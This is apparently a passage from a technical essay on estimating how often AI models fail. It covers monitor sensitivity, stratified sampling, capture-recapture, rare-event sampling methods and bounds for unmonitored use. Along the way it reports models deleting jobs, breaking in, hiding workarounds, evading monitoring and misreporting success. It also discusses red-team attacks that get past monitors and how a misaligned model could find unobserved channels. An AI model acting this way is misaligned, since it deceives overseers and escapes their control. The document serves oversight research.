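Raising the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate from no failures to one in 900 records, and lowering it slightly gives an impossible negative rate. Errors in sensitivity matter less here. With a specificity of 99.1%, halving the sensitivity to 45% only doubles the estimate.

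Measuring specificity accurately enough is hardly practical. If one record in 100,000 is a failure and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless records, the developer must know that 1% rate extremely precisely. Estimating it with a standard error of even half the true failure rate would require about 400 million records that someone has established are harmless.

Some detectors have low specificity by design. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. This is a reasonable way to stop harm, but it means the number of blocked queries mostly reflects how many people ask about biology.

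Having people check the flags avoids most of this difficulty. If they remove every false alarm, the estimated total is the number of confirmed failures divided by the monitor's sensitivity. One hundred confirmed failures would mean about 111 in total at a sensitivity of 90%, and about 333 at 30%. Sensitivity is then the weak point, because the developer needs to know it for real failures, including ones nobody has found.

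### Reading risky records more often

Reviewers can learn more in the same hours by reading more records from categories where failures are likely. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the records into categories, samples each category at its own rate, and weights each failure by the inverse of its category's rate. A failure from a category sampled at 25% counts as four, and one from a category sampled at 0.2% counts as 500.

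A hypothetical log of 10 million conversations contains 1,000 failures, with 900 in a risky category of 100,000 conversations and the other 100 spread over the remaining 9.9 million. A simple random sample of 30,000 conversations would contain three failures on average, and the estimated total would have a standard error of about 580. If reviewers instead read 20,000 risky conversations and 10,000 ordinary ones, the standard error would fall to about 320.

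Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the ordinary conversations. About nine times in ten, the reviewers would find no failures in the ordinary sample and estimate roughly 900 in total. Otherwise they would usually find one, which counts as 990 and raises the estimate to about 1,900. If they find no failures in either sample, the ordinary one alone still allows almost 3,000 missed failures, three times as many as a simple random sample of 30,000 with no failures would. Stratifying helps most when the developer is right about where failures occur, and it gives a weaker guarantee about everywhere else.

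Anthropic samples different kinds of internal traffic at different rates, so its monitoring is in effect stratified. Weighting the results to correct for those rates is valid only if every record has a known, nonzero chance of selection. thezvi quotes Anthropic as excluding some non-coding uses from offline monitoring, and no reweighting can recover failures from a category that nobody samples. thezvi recommends giving every output a small random chance of examination, however harmless it seems. This would solve the statistical problem and also prevent a misaligned model from predicting where it could act unobserved.

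Researchers can apply the same principle to a model's outputs before any records exist. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) made a small model trained on children's stories produce unusually complex text far more often than it normally would. They then weighted each story by its normal probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. This works because the researchers control how the text is generated, whereas a developer reading logs cannot choose what users request.

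### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many failures a pair of detectors missed. If detector A finds *a* failures, detector B finds *b*, and they have *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. For example, if A finds 60 failures, B finds 50, and they have 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 80 different failures, so by this estimate they missed about 20.

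The formula assumes that B is equally likely to find a failure whether or not A found it. But a disguised request may get past both. The second column below adds 100 failures that neither detector can recognise.

| | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 200 |
| Found by A | 60 | 60 |
| Found by B | 50 | 50 |
| Found by both | 30 | 30 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |
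| Found by neither | 20 | 120 |

The developer sees the same three counts in both cases, but in the second it has missed six times as many failures as it thinks. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of failure make the estimate too high instead, because they catch few of the same failures. Two language models reading the same transcripts are more likely to miss the same failures, especially if one company trained both.

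Reports from people seem a more independent second source. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents flagged every problem that employees had reported, as well as others. Capture-recapture would put the monitor's sensitivity at 100%. But employees mostly report conspicuous problems, such as a deleted file, which a monitor is also likely to detect, so both could miss subtle sabotage.

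Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts after its models' break-ins provides another overlap. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Anthropic reports that the scan found all four known incidents again. Those four were not a random selection of all such incidents, since earlier searches had been able to find them. Even if they had been, finding all four would show only that the scan's sensitivity is at least 47%, at 95% confidence.

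### What developers publish about sensitivity

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 has the most detailed published figures. Anthropic tested two versions of the monitor that reads both prompts and replies, and the newer version writes out its reasoning before deciding.

| Test material | Flagged by older version | Flagged by newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
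| Real internal transcripts showing recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Medium-effort attack strategies by a METR tester | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The tester's best strategy | about 0% | about 0% |
| A hard public benchmark | 90% | 87% |
| The same benchmark with long harmless text before and after | 5% | 32% |

The tests give no single sensitivity to use in the Rogan-Gladen correction. With 100 confirmed failures, the benchmark result would imply about 115 in total, and the result with harmless text added would imply over 300. Anthropic considers the test with added text less like its real set-up, because in practice the monitor runs many times over one transcript. The tester also developed the attacks mostly against the older version, which may make the newer one look better than it is. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to discover the best strategy unaided, but that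 argument is about the model's abilities and doesn't give the monitor's sensitivity for a model that does discover it.

The monitor's flags go through a second stage, which in April discarded 95% of them before any researcher saw them. Anthropic planted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage brought four of them to researchers' attention. With only five transcripts, the true share could be as low as 34%. The monitor also flagged exchanges from two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on. By August the second stage was losing most of the true detections in two cases, according to thezvi, who considers random losses tolerable but worries that these losses may follow a pattern.

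Anthropic therefore plants failures in production traffic and samples some of that traffic more heavily. It has also done something close to an elusion test. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated evaluations. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random or in other ways that did not depend on the monitor's scores, and they found few important misses. But Anthropic doesn't report the number of transcripts or misses, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound on the miss rate. The review also did not cover production traffic.

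Published failure rates usually aren't corrected for cases the monitor missed. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had been dishonest about working around obstacles, or had tried to hide it, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions "according to our automated offline pipeline". If the pipeline detects one in three such cases, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.0006%.

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents read tens of millions of records in about five months, AiNews reports. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming, and none at the highest level, which covers coherent scheming. If the monitor read 30 million records and catches every case of coherent scheming, the upper bound on the rate of such cases is one in 10 million records. If it catches one case in ten, the bound is one in a million. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in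 which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Neither company appears to have published an elusion test of production traffic with its sample size and result.

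## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A developer can estimate the probability of a failure before ever observing it. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone with access to the probabilities can multiply those of the tokens in a reply to get the probability of the whole reply. For example, if a sentence has nine tokens and the model gives each a 10% probability, it will write exactly that sentence once in a billion attempts on average. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than this, a developer would need about three billion test replies in which the sentence never appeared.

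The calculation covers only one exact wording of the dangerous instructions, but a model can phrase them in many ways. People also send very different prompts. The developer therefore has to estimate how often the model fails on a given prompt and how much that rate varies between prompts.

### Forecasting from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how prompts differ in elicitation probability, which it defines as the chance that a reply to a given prompt shows the behaviour in question. A model may refuse a prompt every time a tester tries it and still answer once in 10,000 attempts. An ordinary test records a pass for that prompt, just as it would for one the model always refuses.

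Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain queries with even higher ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) rises roughly linearly with log *n* once *n* is large. They expected this from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They fit a straight line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

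If *Q*(*n*) is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, and the developer can extrapolate by applying that factor again for each further tenfold increase.

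| Queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A test with one reply per query would almost certainly have found no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that causes a failure in about 1 of every 15 replies.

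To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact, because this takes only one calculation per query. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, on two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had trained them from. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

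The errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors. A factor of ten means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Typical error, line through the highest values | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one reply per query | 19 | 330 |

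A forecast that is off by a factor of 47 can still be informative, because the probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude. Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts, and with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The direction of the errors also matters to a safety case, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line through the highest values was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

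The third row of the table covers a risk that a search for the worst query can miss. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single query is noticeably dangerous.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword for the dangerous substance. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, partly because the probabilities were much higher. Sometimes no test query produced the keyword in more than half of its replies, but some query in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of such cases. In another experiment they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions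 about seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were typically within about 15%, but a model's choice between two given options may differ from what it does when it acts freely.

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a service that handles a billion a day means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking would require generating the queries that the method is meant to avoid.

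### Making rare replies common

Other methods reduce the number of replies a developer has to sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the general problem, low-probability estimation, as estimating how likely a model's output is to have some property when the inputs come from a precisely specified distribution and the probability is too small for random sampling. Wu and Hilton studied it on models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and the rare event was the model's first choice for the next token being a particular token. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

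Their first approach was importance sampling, the same reweighting that Dorman and colleagues later applied to children's stories. The researchers alter the distribution of inputs, then give an input made 100 times as likely one hundredth of the weight. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but it is zero whenever the sample contains no inputs that cause the event.

Activation extrapolation avoids that search. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its output. One version records the final activations for *n* random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the resulting *n*² artificial activations would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent,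 which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Both methods beat direct sampling, and importance sampling beat activation extrapolation.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full replies from five open-weight models with one to 14 billion parameters. They first showed that testing one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. For each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, used without a jailbreak, they generated one reply by taking the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 more. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

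Sampling 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe model's. If the two models differ too much, a few replies carry almost all the weight and the estimate becomes erratic. To prevent this, they either blended the two models' probabilities or had the unsafe model write only the opening and the original model write the rest. With 500 to 1,000 samples, the method matched the estimates from 10,000 replies sampled directly from the original model.

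Dorman and colleagues borrowed methods that physicists use to study events such as phase transitions. Their procedure starts with one story by the small model, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text that scores high for reading difficulty. Repeating this many times gradually moves the stories towards harder text. The researchers strengthened this preference in ten steps and used a standard technique from chemistry to combine all the samples into one estimate for the unaltered model.

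The comparison gave this method and direct sampling about 400 million tokens each. Direct sampling produced 4.2 million stories but few or none at the extremes, while this method estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. Its most extreme estimates were still unsettled, since doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by nearly their full value. All the main results come from one prompt, about a rhinoceros in a forest. The method also needs a score that rises gradually, because a rule that only distinguishes failure from success doesn't show which successes are closer to failure.

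### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and change how they distribute the sampling effort. They adapted the technique from simulations of how proteins bind together. It works as follows:

1. Start a fixed number of replies to the same prompt and give each an equal weight, with all the weights adding up to one.
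2. Let the model extend each reply by a few tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished replies into groups with similar prospects of ending in failure.
4. Copy replies in the small groups and drop some in the large ones, so that every group has about the same number. Divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that failed.

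Suppose 1,000 unfinished replies include ten that look promising. After step 4, there are 500 promising replies and 500 others. The promising ones have a total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. If five of them end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 replies sampled directly would contain no failure about 90% of the time.

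Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped, but bad grouping makes individual estimates vary widely. They grouped early text by the model's activations, which can indicate whether a reply will turn harmful before any harmful text appears, and later text by an automatic harm score. One test used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters and a prompt that led to toxic text about once in 80,000 stories. Each run could use up to 14,336 samples.

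| How they grouped the replies | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|
| Activations, then harm score (best version shown) | 2.2 |
| Activations, then harm score (weakest version shown) | 1.0 |
| Harm score only | 0.4 |
| At random | 0.2 |

A modest gain of 2.2 means that direct sampling, which just asks the model repeatedly, would need 2.2 times as many samples for the same precision. With a poor choice of groups, the method does worse than direct sampling. Averaged over 40 runs, the best version's estimate was within about 4% of the reference value. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.000020, larger than the probability being estimated, 0.000012, so a developer who ran it once could easily get an estimate that is off by a factor of several.

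Angell and colleagues' method did surprisingly poorly on the same prompt. Its results varied so much that direct sampling would have matched its precision with fewer samples, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold to twentyfold saving. The settings differ, and one prompt on a tiny model proves little, but the savings evidently depend on the task. Liu and colleagues again found their own method more accurate on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, but several of the failures there were not very rare. For a disinformation request that succeeded 2.6% of the time, 1,024 direct replies would have given about as precise an estimate as their method did.

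Weighted Ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity threshold, then reused them after lowering the threshold. At the lowest threshold, the best versions of Weighted Ensemble were accurate to within about 2%, while two methods that steer the model towards failure gave estimates roughly 60% too low because they had rarely sampled the newly included kind of failure. Developers revise their lists of prohibited behaviour often enough for reusable samples to be useful.

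### How to score an estimate

Researchers can compare these methods only if they agree on which errors are worse. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* as *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more heavily suits safety work, but an estimate of zero gets an infinite score, and importance sampling often returns zero. They therefore used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them. A developer would not have those probabilities in practice.

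Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no such adjustment:

∫ (*t* − *p*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *q*

The small number *ε* keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent *α* determines how much more the score penalizes underestimates than overestimates. It penalizes them about equally when *α* is 1.5, and the formula equals the earlier score when *α* is 2 and *ε* is zero. Parulekar and Liu give rarer events more weight when they average results at *α* = 1.5, because more common events would otherwise dominate the average.

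They also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting to activations. It keeps a population of 2,000 activations. In each round, it discards the 60% furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly. Multiplying the shares that survive each round gives the estimated probability, so 20 rounds at 40% correspond to about one in 90 million. The table compares this method with activation extrapolation on Wu and Hilton's small models.

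| Model | Splitting, equal penalties | Extrapolation, equal penalties | Splitting, low estimates penalised more | Extrapolation, low estimates penalised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| Two layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Whether extrapolation or splitting is better depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalized. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting is closer to the truth on average but occasionally gives an estimate thousands of times too low. Both did better on average than importance sampling, which often found no example of the event and returned zero. This reverses the ranking in the 2024 study, partly because Parulekar and Liu corrected an error in the published code for extrapolation.

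Overestimating is usually the safer mistake in a safety case, but extrapolation tends to overestimate only because its independence assumption happens to fail in that direction on these models. Even here, some of its estimates must have been far too low, because the stricter score penalises high estimates very little and extrapolation still averaged 2,017. Parulekar and Liu warn that their own estimates are not certified bounds on harmful behaviour in deployment. The reference values are also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50%.

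### What every estimate takes for granted

Each of these methods estimates how often a particular program will flag a model's outputs on inputs that the researchers chose. More computation makes that estimate more precise but doesn't make the inputs more realistic or the program more accurate.

When failures are rare, an automatic judge's false alarms can outnumber them, just as a monitor's can. This casts doubt on some of the results from repeated requests to open models. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000 could account for Olmo's entire 17.9%, but it would have to wrongly flag about one in 7,400 to account for Llama's 74%.

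Reading the flagged replies would remove the false alarms, but it would not reveal harmful replies the judge missed. The keyword test on Claude 3.5 Haiku can make both errors, because a warning may contain the keyword and correct instructions may omit it. A score can also measure the wrong thing. Many of the hardest-to-read stories that Dorman and colleagues found were not advanced prose but gibberish, with one syllable repeated dozens of times. Like any detector, a judge also misses unforeseen kinds of failure and harmful projects spread over many replies.

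The choice of inputs matters at least as much. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the chance for another. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated users never changed a query after a refusal, although a real attacker would.

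A developer can make the test more realistic by drawing queries from its own logs. This works for use that resembles the logged use, but the logs contain no queries from customers whose use isn't recorded. If the worst query in 1,000 from those customers worked once in 1,000 tries, rather than once in 10,000 as in the earlier example, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from one in 60 to one in six. The developer could calculate forecasts for several plausible groups of users, including hostile ones, and use the highest in its safety case. It would still have to justify its choice of groups, and whether any measured rate carries over to unmonitored use is a separate question.

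Jones and colleagues suggest calculating elicitation probabilities during deployment, as a running measure of how close a model is to failing. A provider with a zero-retention contract could in principle do this before deleting each prompt and keep only the number, if the contract allowed it. That would help with known failures on the provider's own servers, but not with failures in a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

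An altered model needs a new estimate, because the probabilities depend on the exact weights, the system prompt and the randomness setting. The developer of an open-weight model can repeat the estimate for altered versions that are public, but not for private ones. Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models without further training, and anyone who has the weights can do the same. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance in the published model may be the altered model's usual reply.

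## Bounding the part that nobody monitors

Sampling, error correction and forecasting all produce a failure rate for use that somebody can examine. The top claim of a safety case usually covers all use, including conversations on private machines and in zero-retention accounts. The difficulty can be set out in four steps:

1. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates in monitored and unmonitored use, weighted by how much use falls into each.
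2. Records of monitored use reveal only the first of these rates.
3. Unless somebody assumes a connection between the two rates, the second could be anything from 0 to 100%.
4. More monitored records therefore can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from unmonitored use.

If *c* is coverage, *m* the failure rate in monitored use and *u* the rate in unmonitored use, the first step is

overall rate = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

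This arithmetic holds as long as coverage and the rates count the same unit, such as conversations. The second step holds even though the same model often answers in both places. A developer that uses what it has learned about the model in one place to draw conclusions about the other is assuming that the prompts, the safeguards and the model's behaviour are alike in both, and a safety case has to state and defend this assumption.

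### What the data allow on their own

Partial identification is a branch of statistics, developed mainly by economists, for quantities that the data confine to a range but can't determine exactly. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical imprecision comes from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem remains however large the sample is, and only better data can reduce it.

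Manski's simplest example is a survey in which some answers are missing. An analyst who assumes nothing about them can calculate the result twice, first giving every missing answer the lowest possible value and then the highest. The gap between the two results, as a fraction of the full scale, equals the share of answers that are missing. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, calls the two results worst-case bounds.

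Suppose a developer monitors 90% of conversations and has established that at most one in a million of those fails. If every unmonitored conversation were a failure, the overall rate could reach 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.00009%. Examining a thousand times as many monitored conversations might lower the monitored bound to one in a billion, but the overall bound would still be 10.00000009%. If people run a model only on their own machines, the developer monitors none of its use, and the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, a range that *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes as uninformative.

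Such wide ranges have long been unpopular. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, then decided that the results were too wide to be useful. A developer may also object that 10% is absurd, because with a billion conversations a month it would mean 100 million failures, and people would have noticed. That is a good reason to reject 10%, but it relies on evidence from outside the logs, and that evidence might not be enough to distinguish 1,000 failures from 10,000.

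The usual alternative is to assume that data are missing at random, which here means that *u* equals *m*. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and nobody assigns conversations to unmonitored channels at random.

Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. Suppose a developer operates in three regions with coverage of 80%, 90% and 99.9%, and assumes that the overall failure rate is the same in each. The rate must then lie within all three worst-case ranges, so the region with the best coverage sets the upper bound at about 0.1%. This is a hundred times lower than 10%, but still a thousand times higher than the rate in monitored use. Stronger assumptions give narrower conclusions that people have less reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

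### What a ratio does to the bound

A developer can also assume that the failure rate in unmonitored conversations is at most *k* times the monitored bound. The overall bound is then the monitored bound multiplied by *c* + (1 − *c*)*k*. The table shows this overall bound, in failures per million conversations, when the monitored bound is one in a million.

| Largest assumed ratio | 1% unmonitored | 10% unmonitored | 50% unmonitored |
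|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 10.9 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 100.9 | 500.5 |

With 10% of use unmonitored, raising the assumed ratio from 10 to 100 raises the bound from 1.9 to 10.9 in a million, even though the monitoring records are the same. A reader who sees only the final bound can't tell how much of it comes from the three million checked conversations and how much from a guess about the ratio.

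Working backwards from the limit in the top claim can help. If the limit is five failures per million and 10% of use is unmonitored, the claim holds if the ratio is at most (5 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 41. Reviewers can then argue about whether 41 is plausible, which is easier than agreeing on a best estimate.

The bound depends as much on the size of the unmonitored share as on the ratio, and for open weights that size is largely unknown. In the earlier open-weight example, coverage could be 91% or 10%. With a ratio of 10, the bound is 1.8 in a million at 91% coverage and 9.1 in a million at 10%. Developers can misjudge the share even on their own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the transcripts that its first review of hacking evaluations had missed only while assembling material for METR.

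A ratio can also make extra data look more useful than they are. If the monitored bound falls to one in a billion and the developer keeps the ratio at 10, the overall bound falls to 1.9 in a billion, though nobody has learned anything about unmonitored use. This is legitimate if there is reason to think the two rates rise and fall together. But if the original argument was that unmonitored failures are no more common than ten in a million, the overall bound cannot fall below one in a million.

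### Evidence for a ratio

Assuming a ratio is one form of the transport assumption, which is that a rate measured in one setting also holds, or is a ceiling, in another. Assuming a ratio of average rates is weaker than the version Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use for campaigns, where the ceiling has to hold after every possible history.

Researchers who have records from two settings can measure how well failure rates in one predict those in the other. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did this with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and used an AI judge to count 19 kinds of failure. They compared the resulting rates with estimates from private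 ChatGPT traffic. In 95% of cases, the WildChat-based prediction was within a factor of 11 of the production rate, despite the age of the conversations.

For six kinds of failure related to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misreporting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is unsurprising because WildChat is mostly short chats, but it means a ratio of 10 that suits ordinary conversation could be far too low for agents.

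*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used conversations with one OpenAI model to forecast the failure rates of its successor. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model runs a pointless web search as if the search tool were a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

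Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Matching the tools and safeguards may therefore matter more than matching the conversations, at least when the conversations come from the same product a few months apart.

Neither study tests the step that a safety case needs. Williams and colleagues left out business and API traffic, temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. WildChat's users had even agreed to have their conversations published. The results therefore support a ratio of around 10 only for common conversational failures among people with little to hide. They don't cover very rare failures either. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions this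 limit for risks that appear once in tens of millions of conversations.

Similar safeguards are another possible justification, but protection varies between companies, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement. The announcement also reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose about 40-fold between two generations of models. A host still serving the older generation would be much easier to attack, though it wouldn't necessarily have 40 times as many failures.

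Outsiders sometimes have records that the developer lacks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. About 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and in about 2% the agent seriously misrepresented its success. Anthropic's figure for its model Mythos 5.1 working around restrictions in internal use was below 0.01% of completions. These figures don't show how much the underlying rates differ, because they cover different behaviours and one counts sessions while the other counts completions. The percentages differ by a factor of at least 200, but 2% of sessions would equal 0.01% of completions if each session contained 200 completions and each bad session contained one bad completion.

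Incident reports can provide a rough check. Suppose there are 100 million unmonitored conversations a month, and outsiders report five serious failures that match nothing in the developer's logs. If people report one failure in 20, there were about 100 failures, or one per million conversations. If they report one in 2,000, there were about 10,000, a rate 100 times higher. This check therefore replaces the developer's assumption about the ratio with an assumption about how often people report failures.

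A victim survey avoids that assumption by asking a random sample of people whether they have been harmed, as criminologists do to estimate unreported crime. But if 10,000 people answer and none has been harmed in the past year, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 15,000 victims in a country of 50 million. Fraud victims also may not know that the person who deceived them used AI, let alone which model. And a survey can't detect a weapons project that is still under way, because it has no victims yet.

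Sampling the unmonitored traffic would give better evidence. A provider could choose zero-retention customers at random and ask them to let an independent reviewer examine their traffic for a week. If 70% agreed, the provider could estimate the rate among customers willing to be reviewed. The rate among the other 30% would remain unknown, and it might be different if they refused because of what their traffic contains.

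### When misuse moves

The ratio can change because people respond to monitoring. Suppose a billion conversations a month contain 1,000 evenly spread failures, so 900 fall in the monitored 90%. Some of the people responsible then move to unmonitored channels and continue as before. They are too few to affect the amount of traffic in each part.

| Share of monitored misuse that moves | Monitored failures | Unmonitored failures | Ratio of rates |
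|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 450 | 550 | 11 |
| 90% | 90 | 910 | 91 |
| 99% | 9 | 991 | 991 |

The total stays at 1,000, but the monitored rate falls from one in a million to one in 100 million. A developer could easily mistake this drop for the effect of better safeguards. If 90% of the misuse moved and the developer kept its assumed ratio of 10, its estimate of the overall rate would be 0.19 in a million, about a fifth of the true figure.

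In these terms, a ratio of 10 means that slightly less than half of the misuse has moved, and a ratio of 100 means that about 91% has. These shares may be easier to discuss with people who investigate crime than an abstract ratio.

Each kind of failure needs its own ratio. In the earlier example with 80% coverage, the ratio was 1 for all failures together but 16 for severe ones, of which only 20 in 100 left a record.

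There is evidence that some misuse moves away from monitored services. Cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report include the platform that rerouted requests Claude would refuse and the surveillance system that ended up on local models. The use of altered image models to make child sexual abuse material is weaker evidence, because some of the people involved may never have tried a monitored service.

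Other cases in the same report suggest that many people stay, including the Russian-speaking espionage operator and the user who kept going even though Claude often refused. Staying can be rational for someone who wants the most capable model, since open models still trail the best closed ones by months. People also underestimate how closely a company watches, or don't think about it.

These cases can't show how common moving is. Investigators at a monitored service mostly find people who still use it, even if most misusers have left. A developer could learn more from customers who switched to zero data retention, since aggregate counts of their earlier flags may still exist. If those customers had been flagged at three times the rate of others, a ratio of 1 would be hard to defend. The comparison could still be too reassuring, because someone who planned serious misuse from the start might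 have waited until after the switch.

Altered models make a single ratio especially misleading, because they may fail far more often than the originals. The next table divides the unmonitored 10% into three groups, with invented rates.

| Part of use | Share of use | Failures per million in this part | Contribution to the overall rate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
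| Businesses with zero data retention | 8% | 3 | 0.24 |
| Unaltered model on other companies' servers | 1.9% | 10 | 0.19 |
| Copies with safeguards removed | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

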